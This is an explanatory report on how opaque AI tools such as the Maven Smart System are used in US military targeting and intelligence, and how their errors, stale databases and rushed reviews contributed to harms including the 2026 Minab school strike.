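# Operational risks of opaque AI in military targeting and intelligence

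## What opaque military AI is and how it is used in targeting and intelligence

Opaque military AI is software that finds targets, ranks them or summarises intelligence for armed forces, but whose users cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Most of it uses machine learning, in which developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe opacity as the lack of any reliable way, for users or even developers, to see how a system gets from an input to an output. They treat it as a matter of degree that depends on the person as well as the machine. An engineer with the code and a month to study it may understand an output that a targeting officer on duty cannot.

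Much of the software in a modern headquarters, such as digital maps and older programs that follow hand-written rules, is not opaque in this sense. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. This is useful when tracing an error, since a single platform can contain a neural network, a database and a chat window.

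### The targeting cycle and where AI enters it

Targeting means choosing and prioritizing targets and matching each with a suitable response. *Joint Publication 3-60* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides this work into six phases, and *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (US Marine Corps, 2025) uses a similar cycle.

Suppose analysts suspect that a compound outside a city stores missiles. In phase one, the commander has already set objectives and given guidance on what forces may strike. In phase two, target development, staff open an electronic folder on the compound and collect what the intelligence agencies know about it. Once the folder meets a set standard, they add the compound to a list of candidates. The officer with authority to validate targets may then ask the wider intelligence community to vet the compound, but the governing instruction does not require it. The officer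 can place the compound on the joint target list, which carries no restrictions, on a restricted list with conditions such as a ban on a certain munition, or on the no-strike list, or can send it back for more work.

Staff next match weapons to the compound and estimate the harm to nearby civilians (phase three). The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces (phase four). Units plan and carry out the strike (phase five), and analysts assess the result (phase six), which informs the next round. This process is called deliberate targeting, and it plans strikes days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting is for targets identified too late to be included in the plan. Staff then have hours, and they run a shorter sequence within phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

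Machine learning is used at several points in this cycle, and object recognition is its oldest use. A model trained on example images marks vehicles, weapons or aircraft in drone video and satellite pictures. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to do this. In a demonstration, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, explained that the aim was to spare people from staring at a screen for 16 hours a day (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Such models can fail when the setting changes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not necessarily perform well over Russia or Germany. Operators do not always notice the drop in performance.

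Fusion software also combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications about the same compound into a single map entry. The next step is ranking targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in the US war on Iran that began in February 2026, commanders could use a platform to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The platform also proposed which unit should strike and with what munitions, so its functions extended from phase two into phase four.

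Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest addition. They draft reports, condense long ones into briefings and explain changing situations. According to Klare, one such model, Anthropic's Claude, was added to the US targeting platform in late 2024. The government has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies. With the model in place, the platform could go through damage reports after a strike (phase six) and produce a new target list (phase two) within minutes. Probasco and colleagues worry most about the breadth of these tools. An operator can ask them for anything, including tasks that nobody has tested them on.

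### Four sources of opacity

The first source of opacity is the model itself. A large neural network has so many weights and connections that even someone who understands the mathematics cannot trace them all. Wood and Rebera call this opacity in practice, and add that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. They also describe opacity in principle, where the patterns inside a model don't correspond to anything a person can identify. Researchers on explainable AI try to build systems that give reasons along with their outputs, which Wood and Rebera regard as a partial remedy. Improving only a model's accuracy reduces the number of mistakes, but the remaining ones are as hard to explain as before.

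Trade secrets create a different kind of opacity, because the vendor may understand how its product works and not tell the customer. When Probasco and colleagues reviewed a sample of mostly American products, they had no exact information about the inner workings of each. It is hard to judge from outside how far the Pentagon can look inside the software it buys. A Marine Corps message reported by Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes the US platform as government-owned but contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. Stanley has called the same platform Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". Neither description specifies who may read the code or see the test results. A contract that gives the buyer a right of inspection would address this opacity, while a new model from the same vendor under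 the same terms would not.

Classification primarily keeps information from the public. Wood, Robbins and colleagues had to make educated guesses about some systems because the design details are secret or only partly published. When DefenseScoop asked about the use of Maven in the spring of 2026, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and Palantir referred the questions back to the Pentagon. Secrecy can also limit what people inside the armed forces see. An analyst cleared for one network may see a conclusion whose source is held on another. Only officials who grant access or declassify material can change that.

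The last source of opacity is the user interface. It may display a target symbol without showing which sensor or report it came from, how old the information is, or how confident the model was. Software without a neural network can have the same problem. In a 2018 example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, software pulls in weather data automatically, and users see it without knowing its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has reviewed it. They may then base a decision about risk on figures that are wrong or out of date. Combining sources makes the problem worse, since the appeal of one picture in place of eight or nine is that users don't have to look at each one. Designers could fix much of this by displaying sources, dates and confidence. If the interface stays the same, a better model won't make it any easier for users to question what they see.

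Bad data is a separate problem from opacity. Even a fully interpretable model would give a wrong answer if its data were out of date, as the maps used in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 apparently were.

### Decision support, autonomy and the human approval step

Most of the tools described so far are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend but leave the decision to a person. Probasco and colleagues distinguish them from AI that physically controls a weapon, for example by guiding a missile in the last stage of its flight or steering a swarm of drones. An autonomous weapon can select and engage a target without human input at that moment.

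The same recognition model can be used as a decision aid or as part of an autonomous weapon, but its errors can have different consequences in each. In an example from Wood and Rebera, security services use an opaque model to flag threats, and it flags someone who is unarmed. If the model is only an aid, a person reviews the video, sees no weapon, and corrects the mistake. If it is part of an autonomous weapon operating out of communication range, there may be nobody who can stop the attack.

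The example is fair, but it depends heavily on the video, which gives the reviewer evidence that the model did not produce and that a person can judge by eye. A building is harder to judge. From above, an ammunition store and a flour warehouse may look much the same, and the officer who must approve the strike may have little to go on except the recommendation and the records the software used to make it. Approval in that situation gives a commander someone to hold responsible, but it does not reveal why the system picked the building.

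Wood and Rebera accept that a human in the loop does not guarantee control. The person may misunderstand the system, be unable to follow every step, be too slow, or fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. They argue for relying on trained judgment, because soldiers of good character and experience can use a tool responsibly without fully understanding it, so long as they know enough about what it does. This seems partly right, but soldiers have very little on which to base their judgment when a screen hides its sources.

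It also needs time. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure does not show how many people looked at each target or for how long, and staff may have developed many of the targets well before the war. Still, it explains why Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

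### Maven in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built platform on which the US military combines intelligence and plans strikes. It grew out of the 2017 project on drone video and now covers much more. In Stanley's demonstration, a few clicks on a map turned an object into a "detection" and moved it into a workflow. The software then offered courses of action and helped the user pick the aircraft or unit for the strike, and the user could send the chosen option for execution without leaving the program. A former senior defense official complained to DefenseScoop that people who watched this wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Much of what the demonstration showed was ordinary mapping and workflow software, though opaque models supplied some of what appeared in it.

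Palantir builds Maven, and the Pentagon's central AI office runs it. That office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to the department's announcement in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a presidential order on terminology and marks no technical change. Under a March 2026 memo, officials were to move the running of Maven to this office from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, and to make it a permanent budgeted program by the end of September. It is less clear who directs the program day to day, which matters to a unit that finds a fault and wants someone to fix it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons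 would not confirm the director's name in late November, and that an anonymous source said the colonel in the post had left it.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. About 50,000 people had access in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command, a large US headquarters responsible for a region or function, was already using it in March. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. It has replaced six to ten older systems, by Stanley's rough count in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).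 The Pentagon has capped Palantir's contract at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

### The authoritative database and battle damage assessment

Maven displays a great deal of information from other sources. Its target folders are backed by an authoritative database, the official record that staff use to develop targets. Other tools read this database but may not be able to change it. The US military has long used the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds entries on installations, forces and equipment around the world, as well as the target lists and no-strike lists. A system called MARS is due to replace it, and in 2025 the Marine Corps expected the two to run alongside each other for several years.

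MIDB is a group of databases that continuously replicate across hundreds of nodes, on several networks and at different levels of secrecy, so entries spread widely even when they are wrong. Each kind of entry has a "responsible producer", an organisation, usually at a combatant command, that is charged with keeping it current. A Maven user who spots an outdated building on the map usually does not belong to that organisation.

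Battle damage assessment is a three-stage review of what a strike hit and what effect it had. In the first stage, analysts estimate the physical damage from what they can observe. In the second, they use all available intelligence to judge whether the target can still function and how long repair or replacement would take. In the third, they assess the whole system the target belonged to, such as an air defence network. The Marine Corps advises analysts to confirm each conclusion with more than one intelligence source, but acknowledges that a drone assigned to assess a past strike is often unavailable to find new targets.

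At none of these stages do analysts directly check whether the target was correctly identified in its folder. They can establish that a strike destroyed a building listed as a missile store, and that the building has stopped functioning, without learning that it never held any missiles. A separate collateral damage assessment covers harm to people and objects that were not lawful targets. When a command approves its assessment reports, it can send them out in a form that updates the databases automatically. The changes, including any mistakes, then appear in the target folders and on the maps.

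Dealing with an error in an opaque system may continue after the operation ends. Someone has to notice the error, often without any warning from the software. Investigators have to find the cause, which may be the model, the data, the procedure or an order. The responsible producer has to correct the entry, and everyone who relied on it has to correct their own work. Commanders have to decide whether to withdraw or replace the model while their staffs are still using it. Users then have to relearn how far to trust the system's output.

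## How one wrong output misdirects forces, delays responses and enters databases

An error in a targeting system does harm when people or other software act on it. A single error can lead commanders to send aircraft or weapons to the wrong place, and then keep staff busy for hours on false alarms while real threats go unanswered. Someone may also save the same error in a database, where others find it and build on it.

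### Forces sent to the wrong place

Suppose a recognition model marks a lorry in a satellite picture as a missile launcher. In Maven, a yellow box appears around the lorry, and a user can move to a strike order without leaving the program. The software helps the user choose an aircraft or unit by comparing distance, fuel and time to strike, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Even if all of those calculations are correct, the strike can still hit a lorry because the original label was wrong.

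Before Maven, staff moved detections from one system to another by hand. This was slow and led to copying mistakes, but it presumably also gave several people a chance to look at the picture.

A wrong output can misdirect forces even if nobody fires. A drone that leaves its station to look at the lorry stops watching what it was watching before. If a strike follows, the force also uses up a weapon. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), an oversight report to Congress, puts the munitions that US forces had used in the Iran war by 29 June at $22.3 billion. Dividing that by the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days gives about $1.7 million per target. This average is very rough, since the two figures cover different periods and the total may include weapons fired in defence.

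*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most US surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the error lay in treating it as a threat, though it is unclear what else the commander knew.

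Strikes also hit the wrong place without AI. In an interview, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter with a 2026 book on Project Maven, describes an example from Afghanistan in 2001 (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). A targeting device ran out of battery, and when it came back on, its own location had replaced the enemy's coordinates. The missile hit the US team that had called for it. An engineer can easily explain that fault, but it may be impossible to find out why a neural network made a mistake about a lorry.

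### False alarms and the queue

When targets are rare, even a good model produces mostly false alarms. This example uses illustrative numbers for a real task. OODA Loop's *AI warfare becomes real for US military with Project Maven* (2024) cites a US Central Command official as saying that Maven had located rocket launchers in Yemen.

Suppose a system scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects. Staff receive 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, so 31% of the 288 alerts are right. The system still classified 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy.

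If a system issues 288 launcher alerts and 198 are false, staff who send a drone to look at each alert for two hours use 396 drone-hours on objects that are not launchers. If they can check 20 alerts an hour, they need 14.4 hours to check them all, instead of 4.5 hours for the 90 true alerts alone. If they take the alerts in no particular order, the average launcher on the list waits about seven hours instead of about two, and a mobile launcher can fire and drive away in that time.

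Twenty drone checks an hour would also require 40 drones in the air at once. With ten drones, checking the full list would take almost 58 hours. If the system rescans the area every 12 hours and produces 288 new alerts each time, but staff can clear only 240 between scans, the backlog grows by 48 with each scan.

The table shows what happens when the number of launchers or the false-alarm rate changes. In every row, the system scans 10,000 objects and finds 90% of the launchers.

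| Launchers present | Other objects wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Hours to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% | 14.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 900 | 180 | 83% | 54.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% | 10.4 |

With only 10 launchers left, 4% of the alerts are correct, although the model has not changed. This matters late in a campaign, after forces have destroyed most of the real targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites reports that in July the head of Central Command told Washington that the list of Iranian targets "had been mostly exhausted". A former senior military official quoted in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* said that pressure to find new targets grows as any conflict goes on.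 Commanders may therefore ask for more targets when a smaller share of the alerts is correct.

Staff can shorten the wait by starting with the alerts that have the highest confidence scores, provided those scores are reliable. They can also dismiss obvious mistakes by eye. Maven's first users, in Somalia in 2017, had trouble even with this. Manson told Hendrix that the early algorithms picked up everything and flickered on and off, because the software judged each frame of video separately. The analysts soon stopped using them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that they later found the tool helpful, even though more than half of its detections were wrong. Analysts can tolerate that error rate when they can dismiss a wrong detection at a glance, but it would be much harder to accept if each one used up two hours of drone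 time.

The volume has since grown much larger. In his May 2025 keynote, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), spoke of millions of detections a day. At one million detections a day, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 errors daily.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders also want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. It describes a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

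### Why a missed target costs differently

The system in the example also misses 10 launchers. Nobody sends a drone to look at them, so these misses do no harm until a launcher fires, when it may destroy a ship or a barracks. A false alert usually wastes a little time, but it does far more harm if someone strikes without checking.

Developers trade missed targets against false alerts by setting a threshold, the confidence score above which the software shows an alert. If they lower it so that the system finds 95 launchers but flags 4% of the other objects, staff gain five launchers and 198 more false alerts. Those false alerts take up 396 drone-hours, or about 79 for each additional launcher. The queue also grows to 24.6 hours, which delays the response to the 90 launchers the system would have found anyway.

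Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a launcher can do. A check makes sense when the chance that an object is a launcher, multiplied by the value of finding one, exceeds the drone time needed to look. If finding a launcher is worth 200 drone-hours and a look takes two, staff should look at anything with more than a 1% chance of being one. A strike must require a much higher probability than a second look, yet a Maven user can go from one step to the other on the same screen.

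The right threshold also depends on the place. Manson told Hendrix that people in the military consider algorithmic war less risky at sea than in a city, because a miss at sea hits water rather than civilians. That is true of a weapon that misses, but it is less reassuring when a model mistakes a fishing boat for a warship and the weapon hits it.

The best argument for using the models is that people miss things too. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human observer had seen.

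### Published figures for Maven's accuracy

The 90% and 2% in the example are assumptions because no public source gives both rates for Maven. The published figures are old and hard to compare.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in late 2017. Bloomberg published lower figures for Maven in 2024, which the Kyiv Independent cites in *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell to 30% in snow.

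Accounts of the lowest figure differ. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* attributes a fall below 30% to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. But *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* says the training data emphasized deserts and the success rate dropped elsewhere, which better fits the account that links the lowest figure to snow. Either way, the model did badly when the ground looked different from how it had in training. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, adds that the algorithms had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

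Developers can often repair such failures once they know about them. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

The 2024 figures appear to measure how often Maven recognised a tank that was there. They do not include false alarms, so readers cannot use them to calculate what share of its alerts were right. If Maven found 60% of the launchers in the example and still wrongly flagged 2% of other objects, 23% of its alerts would be right. If it found only 30% of the launchers, 13% would be right. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, so the 2024 figures do not describe Maven in late 2026.

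There appears to be no newer public figure for Maven's accuracy in the field. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on NGA's website, lists among Maven's successes that its models have improved "to meet or exceed human" performance, but gives no number. *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), the agency deputy director's testimony to Congress in March 2026, reports more than 30,000 active users of the agency's part of Maven and object detection times cut by up to 80% "in some cases", but gives no error rate. Whitworth had told the 2025 conference that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the agency ran its models on new data. Speed is valuable, but unless the false-alarm rate also falls, a faster model only fills the queue sooner. Whitworth also announced that the agency had accredited two models, but did not give their scores.

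Outsiders cannot estimate an error rate from strikes either, because the US military keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria (*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi, 2026). According to the monitoring group Airwars, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty from strikes in Iraq in early 2024 on targets identified with Maven's help. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not establish that Maven got a target wrong, since a strike on a correctly identified target can also kill a bystander.

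### Allied vehicles that the model has never seen

Training data can omit examples of allies using the same equipment as the enemy. In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defense analyst Branko Ruzic imagines a coalition partner that drives the Soviet-designed T-72 tank. A model trained on T-72s only as enemy vehicles labels the partner's tank hostile with 89% confidence.

That number reflects how closely the tank resembles the hostile examples in training. It is not the chance that this tank is hostile, which depends on who else in the area drives T-72s. If an area held 60 enemy T-72s and 40 allied ones that looked the same, a model like this could correctly recognise all 100 as T-72s, label them all hostile with high confidence, and be wrong about 40 of them.

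Staff often cannot tell from a picture alone whose tank it shows. Carnegie Mellon University's 2024 slides, *Accelerating Insertion of Warfighting Capability using GenAI based Identification of Military Vehicles*, propose using generative AI to answer "Is it friend or foe?" and show a tank identified as a T-90, which more than one army uses. Staff need other information, such as the reported positions of friendly units. Maven can show these positions on its map, but this does not protect a partner whose positions are missing.

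Ruzic's tank is hypothetical, but automated systems have killed allies. In March 2003 a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The inquiry found faults in the procedures and equipment as well as in the identification logic.

Some of Maven's builders argue that AI would prevent such deaths. A team member who witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot", because it could have recognised patterns that the people involved missed. This is plausible if developers have trained and tested the model on allied vehicles. The team member's broader claim, that a machine "can't be worse than a human", does not hold in the T-72 case, because a soldier who had met the allied unit that morning would know its tanks were friendly.

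### Errors that all users share

Ruzic adds that the failure in the 2003 Tornado case was in one battery's identification system, whereas a fault in a shared AI model would recur wherever forces used the model.

If five analysts study the same picture separately, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five instead accept the output of a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the majority will also be wrong 20% of the time, so five analysts will be no more accurate than one.

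Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose *n* analysts each estimate a number, such as the missiles at a base, with error variance *σ²* and a correlation *ρ* between any two analysts' errors. The variance of their average is *σ²*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). If their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), 100 analysts cut the variance to a hundredth. If *ρ* = 0.5, they cut it by almost half, and adding more analysts can never bring it below half. Analysts who attended the same courses and read the same reports already share some errors, so *ρ* was never zero, but a common model probably raises it.

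Units that share a model can all make the same mistake at once, even if the total number of mistakes does not rise. If 100 units each face a separate 2% chance of misidentifying a vehicle, about two will get it wrong. If they all rely on one model with a 2% chance of failing on that vehicle, usually none will, but occasionally all 100 will. Commanders can plan for a small, steady number of errors, but 100 simultaneous ones may leave them with no unaffected unit to turn to. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, warns that because these systems do so much of the work of combining intelligence, "it is easy for design flaws to lead to outsized problems".

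A shared fault does have one advantage, which is that developers can fix it for everyone at once.

An Air Force Research Laboratory paper, as described by Defense One, found that wide use of language models can also make people's thinking more alike. That research was not about targeting, and there seems to be no public measurement of how closely Maven users' errors match. The Pentagon has its own reasons to avoid depending on one supplier. CSIS quotes its technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for language models and would not be again. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is less likely if its developers trained it on the same labelled images.

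### False statements saved as records

An analyst who accepts the false launcher detection from the earlier example may save it to a target folder. The detection can also spread even if the analyst doesn't save it. Markham told Congress that the agency's part of Maven incorporates more than 40 tools belonging to the services and combatant commands.

Other software can then treat the false launcher as evidence. According to CSIS, a former Maven technology chief at the agency told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. If the lorry parks in the same yard on three days and the recognition model misidentifies it each time, the language model may report repeated launcher activity at the site. An analyst looking for confirmation then finds a map symbol, a pattern and a written summary, all of which come from one misread lorry. Intelligence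 officers call this circular reporting. The usual advice to confirm a conclusion with more than one source fails here because the sources are not independent.

Some of these products reach readers without an analyst working on them. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency now issues machine-generated intelligence under a template stating that it "has not been touched by human hands". According to Station HYPO, such products circulate at the highest levels of the US government. The label is useful, but an officer who copies one sentence into a briefing can easily omit it.

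Errors can also spread to allies. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help find possible targets for Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed on 267, according to Kraus. The packages often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. A recipient with only those details would have had little basis for questioning the identification. Maven can now automatically send approved products to partner networks.

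A saved error may also affect the next model. NGA wants to turn more of its analysts' recorded observations into training labels and to give models more feedback from analysts. This is a sensible way to improve the models, but an analyst who wrongly confirms a launcher may teach the next version to make the same mistake.

These errors predate AI. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) describes a pilot who linked information about a threat to the wrong location and struck civilians and friendly forces. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up this kind of error. False assumptions persist once they enter a database, because deleting the original entry does not remove the copies.

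## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US target data still listed the building as military. Most of the evidence about US decisions comes from officials who spoke anonymously, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

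### From naval base to school

The school building originally belonged to the base. Satellite images show it inside the base in 2013 and behind a partition by 2016, according to PolitiFact. The New York Times (2026) found in the imagery that watchtowers near the building had also disappeared, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when the school opened. *Pentagon stays quiet about attack on Iranian school*, Frankel's reconstruction for the Associated Press, places it within the same walled compound as the base. A planner could therefore correctly locate the building in a Guard compound but misidentify its use.

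The school could be found using public information. It had a website and had been online for years, as the title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates. It also appeared in Iranian business listings.

According to a Los Angeles Times investigation, retold in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a US analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the authoritative database, and the information never reached commanders. A US official similarly told Frankel that one analyst had identified the school as much as seven years earlier, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among military staffs and agencies. The people who developed targets did not know that the building was a school.

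The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. The problem extended beyond Iran, as some of the target data that US forces held on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

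Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after it entered the database, but nobody updated the entry. Reviewers who all read the same old entry are likely to make the same mistake, as are analysts who all rely on one model.

Old pictures may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence between the school and the base had stood for at least three years. If the reported age is right, the old imagery already showed the separation, and someone either overlooked it or never connected it to the database entry. However, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* dates the wall around a neighbouring clinic to 2022 or 2023, so only newer pictures could have shown that wall.

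The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees both databases, had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles rather than Iran's navy. When the war began, the navy became a top target, and planners needed information that the agency had not treated as urgent.

### Warnings before the strike

The base was probably a deliberate target, chosen well in advance from a list that US forces had compiled over decades. According to former military leaders cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), military lawyers also check such a list, and a building identified as a school would have been removed from it.

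The DIA's "target coding" labelled the school as military when the agency passed its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used this data to create the strike coordinates. They were supposed to check the data, and intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (July 2026) says that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings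 were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify old information. Analysts could not update all of it before the strikes began.

It is unclear whether this platform was Maven or another program. If CNN's sources are right, the platform showed users that the information was old, and commanders went ahead anyway. In that case, a better display would not have been enough unless it also stopped the target from moving forward until someone had checked it.

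A full recheck would have been a large job, but perhaps a feasible one. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Rechecking 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week would take 25 analysts at one hour per target, or 250 at ten hours. The DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, according to the New York Times. Those analysts had other work, however, and the full target list was longer than one day's strikes. Commanders could also have postponed only the strikes on targets with the oldest data, which would have required far less labour.

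Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but officials have not made clear whether it also requested the optional vetting by the wider intelligence community. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

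Reviewers would normally have had one more chance to catch an error in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who noticed something odd would usually ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. They did not know whether anyone had asked. A reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to.

### The strike and the number of dead

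The first bombs fell on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. local time. Teachers in Minab heard the news and began telephoning parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many parents were still on their way when the missiles hit the school. Accounts of the time differ. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while an injured teacher quoted by Airwars (2026) remembered the first missile at about 11:16 and a second less than a minute later.

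At least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy, and some reports say three. Frankel analyzed satellite images and found that the wider attack struck at least five buildings in the compound. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, hitting the naval base beside the school, and noted that the United States was the only country in the war using Tomahawks. The newspaper also found that the base was attacked again within about two hours.

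Counts of the dead vary. Within hours the governor of Minab reported that 51 students had died, and the next day the education ministry put the number at 149. State media soon reported 168, which some outlets treat as the total and others as the number of children alone. By 11 March Iranian officials put the total at at least 175. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156, which included 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead students, although news reports often call the school a girls' school. By October Airwars had independently identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and counted at least 95 wounded. O'Connor describes the strike as one of the deadliest US attacks on civilians since 1988, when a US warship shot down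 an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

### The inquiry

US forces knew from the start that they had carried out strikes in the area, but an official told Frankel that they needed time to verify Iran's claim about a school. On 4 March the Pentagon showed reporters a map of its strikes, with a marker at Minab's location. Cohen's sources said that within a week of the attack, analysts had completed the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. One source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened, and that "it was obviously old info".

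President Trump blamed Iran for the strike on 7 March. Four days later, the New York Times reported that the military's preliminary findings pointed to an American targeting mistake. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month, asking how far the military had used AI in the Iran strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime.

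The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whose name it has not released. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then kept it for review. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported on 19 June that the inquiry was in its final stages, and Hegseth said later that month that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". By then the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had testified that the attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike, without admitting responsibility.

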